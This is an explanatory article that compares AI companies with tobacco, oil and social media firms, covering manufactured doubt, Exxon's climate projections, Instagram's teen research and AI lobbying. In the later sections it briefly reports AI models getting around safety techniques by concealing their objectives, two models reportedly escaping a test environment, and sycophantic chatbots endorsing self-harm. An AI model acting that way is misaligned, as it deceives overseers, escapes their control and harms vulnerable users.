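# Comparing AI companies to tobacco, oil and social media companies

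## How tobacco, oil and social media companies became examples of hidden harm

The harmful-industry comparison is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) companies behave, or may come to behave, like tobacco, oil or social media companies that hid known harm. Critics of the AI industry, lawyers, legislators and some AI executives make this comparison. They usually have in mind the cigarette makers' campaign against cancer research from 1953 on, Exxon's public statements about global warming, and Facebook's handling of its own research on teenagers. In each case, internal documents eventually became public, and outsiders could compare what staff had written with what executives had said. How much the documents prove varies a good deal by industry.

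### Tobacco

Doctors suspected that cigarettes were harmful well before the industry organised a response. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By late 1953 the findings had reached the popular press. On December 14, 1953, the heads of nearly every large American cigarette maker, though not Liggett's, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response. The next day they met John Hill, founder of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to *Fake News*, Trinity College's online history of disinformation. Hill's firm already worked for the steel, oil and aircraft industries, the historian Allan Brandt notes in *How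 a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*.

The executives could have called the science bad, ignored it or attacked the scientists, Brandt said in an interview with Bully Pulpit, but Hill persuaded them to pay for research instead. Sponsoring medical research implied that the existing studies were inadequate, and it made the companies look like participants in the inquiry rather than its opponents. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* takes this reasoning from Brandt's history of the cigarette.

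On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies ran an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health, promised to cooperate with public health officials, and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The committee paid for real research, but most of its grants went to basic work on the biology of cancer and other diseases, and it largely declined to fund studies of whether smoking caused them. It also ran separate "special projects" in which the industry's lawyers took part.

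Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who tried the government's case against the tobacco industry, found that the evidence that smoking causes disease grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached a consensus only with the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 (*U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*; Kessler, 2006). The companies recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964, but still began their joint campaign of denial in the 1950s, before the science was settled. A useful definition of manufactured doubt, a company's deliberate effort to make evidence of harm look uncertain, therefore has to cover growing evidence as well as settled evidence.

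The phrase that most people now associate with the strategy, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 document titled "Smoking and Health Proposal", in the records of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its unnamed author wrote that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* lists the memo among the Minnesota documents, which the industry had to produce when that state sued it. The memo records one company's communications strategy and cannot establish what the industry knew, but thousands of other documents do.

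Some of those documents came out in 1994, when a leaker sent about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Lawsuits then produced far more through discovery, in which each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant internal documents. The university now keeps them in a searchable library, which let researchers study the industry's planning directly, as *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens to Understand, Expose and Counter* recounts. Some of what they found concerned regulation rather than cancer science. A 1989 planning document prepared for a large UK-based company indicated that tobacco firms knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work, and promoted them to head off mandatory rules and win credibility with governments. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest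 is essential to progress*, the industry's "youth smoking prevention" programmes served the same purpose, and either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it.

On November 23, 1998, the attorneys general of 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest US cigarette makers, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The states had sued to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had spent on treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years and accepted limits on their marketing. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes how they also had to dissolve three industry bodies: the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, which had handled much of the industry's publicity.

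A settlement does not decide the facts, so the court findings came from the federal government's own case. The government sued the major manufacturers in September 1999. A year later, Judge Kessler dismissed its claims for past medical spending but let it proceed under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law that Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. Discovery took four years. Near the end of it, Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents. She fined the company $2.75 million and barred the eleven from testifying, according to the US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. She heard the case without a jury over nine months and ruled on August 17, 2006, in an opinion that was 1,682 pages long, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco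 Industry*.

She wrote that for more than 50 years the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public". They had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted. But the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* that she found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

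The penalties were light compared with the findings. During the trial, an appeals court had ruled that the racketeering law did not let the government take the companies' past profits. Kessler could order them to publish corrective statements and forbid them to rebuild their research bodies in another form. In 2009 the appeals court upheld the manufacturers' liability but returned four parts of her order for further proceedings (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, 2009). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The corrective statements ran in 2017 and 2018, about 64 years after the meeting at the Plaza.

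### Oil

Investigative journalists reported in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had warned its executives about potentially catastrophic global warming since at least 1977. Most later work examined the wording of the company's documents. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in *Science*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) instead measured how accurate the company's forecasts had been.

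Supran and colleagues collected 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists. Twelve of these documents gave both projected temperatures over time and the carbon dioxide levels they were based on. They contained 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003, and 12 of the projections came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. Supran and colleagues then compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019.

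They did this in two ways. The simple way is to compare degrees of warming per decade. But a forecaster can get the climate right and still miss, by guessing wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. So they also compared warming per unit of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

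Of the 16 projections, 10 passed by the per-decade measure and 12 by the forcing measure. Some were high and low variants within a single graph. If each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 passed by the per-decade measure and 9 of 12 by the forcing measure. The range people quote, 63% to 83%, comes from these counts. Exxon's scientists projected an average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, where 100% means perfect agreement with observations and a score below zero means the projection did worse than predicting no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

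The company's executives described climate science as less certain than its own scientists had found it. In an internal memo of 1988, the company's position was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013, and in 2015 he said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C. Its scientists had also estimated, between 1979 and 1985, that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, which is about when it did. In 2004 the company was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited any judgement of the human role. Its researchers'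 error margins were a little wider than those of outside scientists (21% against 16%), but they always excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming.

Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers that anyone in the field could read, so "hid" is not quite the right word for all of this. The projection with the best score, 99%, came from one of those papers, which an Exxon scientist co-wrote in 1985. Exxon's leaders contradicted this science when they addressed the public and investors, even though their own staff had helped to build it and academics already shared it. ExxonMobil disputes the charge that it misled people. Supran and Oreskes have supported fossil fuel divestment and given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the industry, and they disclose both. Their calculation uses public documents and an established method, so a sceptic can redo it.

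### Social media

The Facebook case is the most recent of the three and has the weakest evidence of harm. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, described internal studies leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Researchers at Facebook, which owns the photo-sharing app Instagram, had run focus groups, online surveys and diary studies on teenagers in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they also surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers to records of how long each person used the app and what they saw there.

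One 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, another presentation traced those thoughts to Instagram for 13% of the British and 6% of the Americans. A research manager told colleagues that teenagers often felt "addicted" and unable to stop, though they knew what they saw was bad for them. Top executives reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited it.

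In public, Facebook cited other evidence. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that, in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. That August, two senators asked for the internal studies. Facebook sent a six-page reply that did not include them. It said it knew of no consensus on how much screen time is too much, and it called its research confidential. One of the senators, Richard Blumenthal, responded that the company was copying Big Tobacco. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who believes social media harms teenagers, had visited Facebook's headquarters in January 2020 to discuss that subject. He told Wells and colleagues that nobody there had suggested the company had research showing a problem.

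Facebook replied that the "one in three" figure was being applied to the wrong group, and it was right on that narrow point. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, explained that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems. Of that group, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 problems in the survey, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The slide reporting that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression was based on focus groups of 40 people, chosen because they were struggling.

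The suicide figures shrink even more. Facebook had surveyed 2,605 teenagers in the two countries, and NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens* (2021) counted just 16 who said that suicidal thoughts had started on Instagram. That is about 0.6% of the sample. The percentages in the headlines came from dividing by the small number who reported any suicidal thoughts. (NPR disclosed that Facebook was a financial supporter and that the reporter's husband worked there.)

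Teenagers' own reports that an app harms them are also weak evidence that it does. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers will say they are addicted or harmed if asked, but her study of about 2,100 adolescents found almost no link between measured technology use and distress. Vicky Rideout, another researcher, called the tobacco analogy "a useless distraction" because the evidence of harm was much weaker and social media, unlike cigarettes, can do good. In her nationally representative survey, 43% of young people said that social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said it made them feel worse.

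However, the same objection undercuts Facebook's defence, because the evidence that Instagram helped some girls consists of self-reports from the same survey. *Research on Instagram and teens*, in which the children's advocacy group Fairplay summarises six of the leaked studies, rejects the claim that the Journal misrepresented them. Facebook also held data that could have helped researchers investigate further. Its executives liked to cite studies from the Oxford Internet Institute that found little correlation between social media and depression. The lead researcher on those studies, Andrew Przybylski, complained to Wells and colleagues that people talk about Instagram as if it were a drug, "but we can't study the active ingredient", because the companies kept the data.

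The documents establish that Facebook had worrying results, that its leaders knew of them, and that it withheld them from legislators who asked. They do not establish that Instagram damaged teenagers' mental health on any large scale.

### The legal terms

Much of the argument over these industries involves product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. An injured person can win by showing that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without proving fraud, which the government had to prove against Philip Morris.

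A product has a design defect when the fault lies in its plan, so every unit has it even if the factory makes no mistake. A standard example is a car whose fuel tank sits where a rear collision will rupture it. Courts often ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. Failure to warn means that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. A cigarette company that read the cancer studies in 1953 and printed no warning on its packets could face such a claim. Because the claim depends on knowledge, the best evidence is the company's internal research, which plaintiffs get through discovery. Unfortunately, this means that a company that never studies its product has less evidence to hand over.

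For social media there is a further obstacle. Section 230, a US provision of 1996, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A family that blames Instagram for a daughter's eating disorder will therefore have trouble suing over the photographs she saw, since other users put them there. Lawyers have responded by going after what the company itself built, such as the system that picks the next photograph or the features that keep a teenager scrolling, and pleading those as design defects. (Verdicts and a settlement against Meta, as Facebook's parent company now calls itself, followed in 2026.)

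### "Merchants of Doubt"

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, turned the tobacco story into a general pattern. It describes how a handful of American physicists with distinguished Cold War careers, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, later disputed the evidence on second-hand smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, though none was an expert on most of these subjects. Seitz had run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds before he became a prominent doubter of climate science.

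Oreskes and Conway argued that an industry in this position only has to keep open the question of whether its product is harmful, rather than show that it is safe. It can pay for research into other possible causes, promote the few credentialed scientists who dissent, and press journalists to give both sides equal coverage. Above all, it can ask for more research before anyone regulates. Because science never provides complete certainty, a company that asks for it can keep asking indefinitely while selling its product.

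Later writers have treated the tobacco industry's methods as a playbook. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* credits the industry with the model and describes other industries as adopting it. The European Environment Agency is a little more cautious. It says that from the 1970s tobacco companies reused their 1950s methods on the issue of second-hand smoke, and that other corporate interest groups "appear to use similar tactics".

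The book came out five years before journalists found the Exxon memos and eleven before the Facebook leak. Neither set of documents shaped the book's pattern, so both can serve as rough tests of it. Exxon fits closely, including in its memo about emphasising uncertainty. Facebook fits in part. It withheld its own results while citing reassuring outside studies and telling senators that experts had not agreed. But the experts really had not agreed in 2021, and the leaked studies contain no evidence of anything like the Council for Tobacco Research. A company can make the same public statements whether the uncertainty it cites is real or manufactured. To tell which it is, outsiders need to know what the company's researchers told its executives, and for tobacco and oil that took decades to come out.

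## What the comparison claims about AI companies, and where the likeness breaks

People who call AI "the new tobacco" may be accusing the companies of concealing research, of buying academics' goodwill, or only of lobbying hard. A document that proves one accusation may be irrelevant to the others, so it helps to split the comparison with harmful industries into five claims.

| Claim | What would establish it | Source industry |
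|---|---|---|
| The firm knew of a danger | Internal studies, test results or memos that predate its public statements | Tobacco and oil |
| It hid or denied the danger | Public statements that contradict those records, or a refusal to hand them over | Tobacco and oil; in a milder form, social media |
| It paid for doubt | Grants or publicity campaigns, plus evidence that the firm wanted the harm to look uncertain | Tobacco, then oil |
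| It designed the product to foster dependence | Design records in which staff chose a feature because it made stopping harder | Tobacco (nicotine), then social media |
| It lobbied to delay rules | Lobbying records, plus evidence that the firm privately disbelieved what it told officials | Tobacco, then oil |

A company can know of a danger and publish it, though critics usually treat knowing and hiding as the same thing. The claims about doubt and lobbying depend on motive, and companies pay for research and meet ministers for many reasons. The tobacco papers did so much damage because the people who wrote them stated their reasons. The claim about dependence also depends on intent. Judge Kessler's finding on nicotine was about what cigarette makers did deliberately, whereas a teenager's report of feeling addicted to Instagram does not show that engineers meant to addict her.

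A study of AI lobbying shows why motive is hard to establish. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers at four universities identified 27 patterns by which AI companies get public bodies to serve their interests, and likened them to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The researchers counted 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles. One common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. News articles mostly record what companies did and said in public, so they can show that AI firms lobby the way tobacco firms did, but they rarely show whether the lobbyists believed what they were saying.

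### Who makes which claim

The best-known person to make the comparison is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies had to talk about the dangers of their technology, or they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet about them. He was warning his industry and did not accuse any competitor of already hiding dangers. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* lists some of the dangers he named: that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, that criminals and hostile states will misuse it, and that its makers could lose control of it.

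Amodei's version of the comparison covers only whether companies knew about dangers and kept quiet. It leaves out research funding, dependence and lobbying. It suits Anthropic because it makes disclosure the test of a good company, and Anthropic discloses a good deal.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, had raised the tobacco parallel earlier, including in 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work on AI*. In 2023 he sent the journalist David Sirota a study of technology companies' funding of academics. In *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*, Sirota concluded from the study that the companies were recruiting friendly experts as cigarette makers had, and said they did not want legislators to know about the potential dangers. Tegmark compared the situation to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which experts praise the benefits of a comet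 about to hit the Earth. After the 2024 Seoul AI summit, he extended the parallel to lobbying, which he blamed for pushing the worst risks down the agenda.

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, made a stronger accusation in *We've been here before!* (2026), writing that there is much to suggest that AI companies are "*knowingly* misleading us". As support, she cited tobacco companies' campaigns against public health science, their continued publication of medical research, and similar conduct by petrochemical firms. She saw no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently, since they too fund researchers and face weak regulation.

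That record is a good reason to demand AI companies' internal documents, but it cannot replace them, because "knowingly" is a claim about what particular people believed. Guest and Tegmark also disagree about what the companies are supposed to be hiding. Tegmark fears systems too capable for anyone to control. Guest worries about myths of machine intelligence, people losing their skills while supervising automatic systems, and the fossil fuels the industry burns. An internal memo admitting that a product works badly would therefore support Guest's case but do little to support Tegmark's.

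Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, made claims that are easier to check. In *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, an essay for the Capitol Forum, Meyer (2026) argued that companies benefit when people debate whether a chatbot is alive or has free speech. She proposed asking instead, "What did these companies and executives know, and when?" She pointed out that the tobacco cases had not depended on how a cigarette works.

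Her main example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. She wrote that OpenAI knew its models did this before it released ChatGPT widely. She also cited a study in which leading chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, endorsed harmful actions such as violence and self-harm. Flattering chatbots changed people's perceptions and behaviour for the worse, but people preferred them and were more likely to plan to use them again. If that holds up, flattery both harms users and brings them back, as nicotine did with smokers.

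Meyer makes a fairly strong case that OpenAI knew about the problem and a weaker one that it concealed it. She quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a model trained to assert only what is certain would lack "the magic that people like so much", but he was talking about false statements, not flattery. When OpenAI withdrew an especially sycophantic model, it publicly acknowledged that such behaviour could cause distress. Meyer objects that it did so in a blog post and never contacted the people who had used the model. Her objection is close to a failure-to-warn claim, which does not require concealment.

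Two other episodes in her essay are closer to the tobacco pattern. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on AI safety. The New Yorker later reported that the company gave the team between 1% and 2%, and that Mira Murati, its chief technology officer at the time, said 20% had "never been realistic". The cigarette makers' 1954 promise to cooperate with public health officials is a precedent. Meyer also recounts that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account of a person who later allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Alarmed staff recommended that the company intervene, but it decided not to.

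The computing pledge bears on whether OpenAI misled people about its safety work, and the Tumbler Ridge account on what it knew about one user. Neither shows executives contradicting their own researchers about what the product does to people in general, which is what the Exxon documents show. More may come out. The New Yorker's investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, according to Tech Brew, including memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and notes that Amodei took when he worked there. (Amodei now runs a competitor.)

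### The Exxon version

Few named writers compare AI companies with Exxon in particular. Articles that mention both AI and oil usually describe actual links between the two industries rather than a likeness. DeSmog's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil in Ruining Summer* (2026), for example, complains that technology companies that promised to eliminate their emissions before 2040 are now driving gas plant construction, and that the chip maker Nvidia is working with oil companies on "AI Factories for Energy".

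The blogger Scott Alexander developed the comparison furthest, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (March 2023). OpenAI had just published a statement on how responsibly it would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level. Alexander asked readers to imagine a similar statement from ExxonMobil, promising to do everything environmentalists want, as carefully as possible, once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist would wonder whether there is a single moment when that happens, why the company can't be careful already, and whether its profits will keep it waiting for a final proof that never arrives.

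Alexander raised an objection to this himself. Every half-degree of warming does some damage, but AI may be harmless until it reaches a certain level of ability. In that case, a company could sell chatbots now and start worrying later. He answered that building chatbots now leaves researchers less time to learn how to control a superhuman AI. They need years to do this, and each advance by a leading company brings that AI closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which cut the researchers' time from twenty years to eight, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The equivalent oil company would invent a "super-oil" that floods the major cities in 2031, when solar power would not be ready until 2045.

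This comparison involves almost no secrecy, because the ExxonMobil that Alexander imagines admits the danger and goes on selling oil. The writer Erik Hoel shared Alexander's post and called Exxon "the appropriate analogy". Alexander was less sure, and thought OpenAI's promise to change course later was more believable than the same promise would be from an oil company.

The journalist Karen Hao accepted a different oil comparison in an October 2025 interview with Drilled, a climate news outlet. Her interviewer suggested that both industries call their expansion inevitable and describe the damage as a necessary part of progress. Hao agreed, and called this the trump card of any industry that knows it is doing something wrong. She also said that AI companies used to attract researchers by letting them publish, but that research became secretive after OpenAI spread the idea that open research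 might help bad actors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that "natural gas" and "the cloud" are both pleasant names for dirty infrastructure.

Hao regards AGI as a rhetorical tool that executives reshape for each audience, while Alexander thinks it could kill people. Both compare AI companies to the same oil company despite holding opposite beliefs about the technology, so their agreement on the analogy is little evidence of which of them is right.

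### Usefulness and victims

Oil heats homes and moves food, while cigarettes offer smokers little beyond relief from a craving that cigarettes created. The climate scientist James Hansen has called the comparison of fossil fuels with tobacco "nonsense" for this reason, if Heins quotes him correctly in *'ExxonKnew'*. Like oil, AI also has practical uses. CBS reported that around 300,000 businesses were using Claude by late 2025, for work that included customer service and the analysis of medical research.

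In AI, the benefit and the danger can also come from the same ability, whereas a cigarette company could at least try to remove the tar. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous uses, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon could usually help make vaccines too.

Makers of other useful products have still been accused of misleading people about the harms. Doctors still prescribe opioids for severe pain, but the scandal was about what the makers had told them about addiction. According to Fortune (2023), lawsuits against Exxon accuse it of knowing what its products would do to the climate and misleading the public by sowing doubt. ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that people who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong, and that critics have recast honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. Neither side's case depends on whether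 petrol is useful, and Kessler's ruling did not depend on whether cigarettes did smokers any good. In a design-defect case, though, a court may well consider what users would lose under a safer design, so AI's benefits matter somewhat there.

AI companies can argue that a careful company makes the technology safer by staying ahead of careless ones, a defence no cigarette maker could have used. Alexander explained the reasoning with an example in which the careful companies lead by two years. If they slow down now, they use that time to study weak systems, whereas waiting until dangerous systems are close would let them study those instead, which is more useful. He did not believe the plan would work, because OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, others had matched OpenAI within months, and nobody had kept a lead long enough to use it this way. The plan also requires a company to slow down just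 when its products are most lucrative.

The victims differ as well. Cigarettes mainly harm smokers, although second-hand smoke harms others. The damage from oil falls largely on people who did not burn it. AI companies face accusations of harming both users and other people. Meyer's essay deals with users whom chatbots flatter, but it opens with a man who exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before he shot nine people at Florida State University, two of whom died. Florida has since sued OpenAI, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) surveys that case among several others. Bioweapons and cyberattacks could also harm people who have never used a chatbot, and in November 2026 four nonprofit organisations sued five AI companies over them, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

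This matters in practice because a warning only protects someone who can act on it. A smoker can read the warning on a packet and decide not to buy the cigarettes, but someone attacked by a stranger who had a chatbot's help has no such choice.

### Forecasts, and companies that admit the danger

Cigarette makers denied a harm that researchers had already measured, whereas the largest harms people fear from AI have not happened. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nobody can check such an estimate against a count of victims. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), AI researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

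A good reply to this is that what Exxon knew was also a forecast, made before anyone could detect the warming. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decades of Deceit* (2025) quotes a warning from an internal Shell report of 1988 that, by the time warming was detectable, "it could be too late to take effective countermeasures". People who worry about AI catastrophe make the same argument against waiting for proof.

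Still, Exxon's forecasts had a much stronger basis than forecasts of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control. Exxon's came from physical models and agreed with those of outside scientists. There is no comparable model of existential risk, and informed people disagree enormously about it, so an executive who kept a private estimate of 15% to himself would be hiding an opinion. A company would be hiding test results, however, if it found that its model could help a novice make a pathogen and said nothing, even though nobody had yet been hurt.

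Many AI executives speak openly about the risks of AI, and here the likeness to tobacco is weakest. In the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the risk factors took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, a competitor in AI.

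Employees have been equally open. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology's development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They made the request after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment.

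US law requires some of this candour, since a company must disclose material risks before it sells shares. A long list of risks also protects the company from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned. But these reasons explain the prospectus better than they explain why Amodei was talking about the same dangers on television a year earlier.

Exxon's later conduct gives a better reason for suspicion. Scimex's *ExxonMobil mimicked the tobacco industry in its climate change communications* summarises Harvard researchers' analysis of the company's documents and its paid articles in the New York Times. By the mid-2000s Exxon had largely stopped openly doubting climate change and had begun to call it a "risk", which made something already under way sound like a possibility. A company can therefore admit a risk and play it down in the same sentence. "Risk" is the right word for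 human extinction, but the suspicion has more force with harms that may already have occurred. If a chatbot has encouraged a user to hurt himself, a company that says AI "could" affect mental health is presenting an existing harm as a possibility, as Exxon did.

A candid company may also lobby against the rules that its warnings seem to call for. In August 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen accused the industry of exactly this, because AI companies had warned of cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). The charge does not fit every company equally well. Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political committee that favours AI regulation and opposes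 committees backed by OpenAI's investors. The cigarette makers kept to a common line, but AI companies and their investors are paying for opposite sides of the argument, so the lobbying claim has to be tested firm by firm. (Some critics go further and treat the warnings themselves as a strategy, as AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* does.)

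AI companies' public warnings about the danger make it harder to accuse them of hiding it, but are also evidence that they knew about it. An executive who has put the odds of catastrophe at one in ten will find it hard to say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen it.

### How the source industry changes the policy

People who compare AI companies to tobacco companies tend to ask for warnings and limits on marketing, and sometimes for rules on contact between governments and industry. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, for instance, takes the idea of making such rules binding from the campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. Warnings suit harms to users, and Meyer wants companies to notify people who have talked to a sycophantic model, as the US government made the period-tracking app Flo notify women whose data it had passed on. But if people prefer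 flattery, many of them will keep using the model after reading the notice.

The comparison with oil suggests making AI companies pay for the harm they cause to outsiders. A carbon tax does this for oil because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it. AI harm has no such unit to tax, so the remaining option is to hold companies liable after the harm occurs. This is in one way easier for AI than for oil, because a chatbot's messages can be read out in court, while climate lawyers need elaborate science to connect a company's emissions to a particular heatwave. But liability stops working for a catastrophe, because a company that could never pay the damages has less reason to fear them. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover such harm.

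The comparison with social media supports rules on design. A regulator could limit features that encourage dependence, or require a recall when a model behaves badly, without proving that anyone lied. OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic model suggests that a safer design was available in that case. Meyer would also have companies publish test results before release and tie executive pay to safety. She doubts that they will do much of this voluntarily if less flattery means slower growth.

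All three models come from industries that governments regulated after the damage had begun, so they are a poor fit for a harm that might happen only once. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane or a drug, both of which a regulator must approve before the public can use them. Alexander suggested a weaker measure than prior approval, a set of published conditions that would oblige an AI company to change course, and compared it to ExxonMobil legally binding itself to do so when warming passes 1.5°C. OpenAI's charter already contained a similar promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, perhaps when the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements", and Alexander asked who would decide that the moment had come.

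## Research money and calls for more evidence

Cigarette makers raised doubt about the harms of smoking through a research committee that mostly funded real science. A grant can mislead the public even when every study it funds is correct. Critics therefore take notice when technology companies fund universities, and when people close to the industry ask for more evidence before anyone regulates AI. Honest companies also fund universities, and honest scientists also ask for more evidence, so each case has to be judged on its details.

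### How money can bend research without a false result

Suppose twenty academics study why false news spreads on a social network. Half blame careless users and half blame the system that chooses what people see. The company that runs the network gives grants to four of those who blame users. It asks for nothing in return, and none of the four changes their mind. But they can now hire students and run larger experiments, so they publish more and get promoted. After some years, most papers on the subject are about careless users, even though every one of those papers may be right.

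*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Its example is from heart medicine, where drug companies funded and promoted only the scientists whose methods tended to find that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became leading figures in the field. A company can also fund sound research into another cause of the harm, as Coca-Cola did by funding research into lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

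Technology companies can influence research through access to their data as well as through funding. Most social media companies gave academics extensive access in the mid-2010s and have since withdrawn it. X sent some researchers notices telling them to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Meta opened its data for a set of studies of the 2020 US election, but the two academics in charge already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission".

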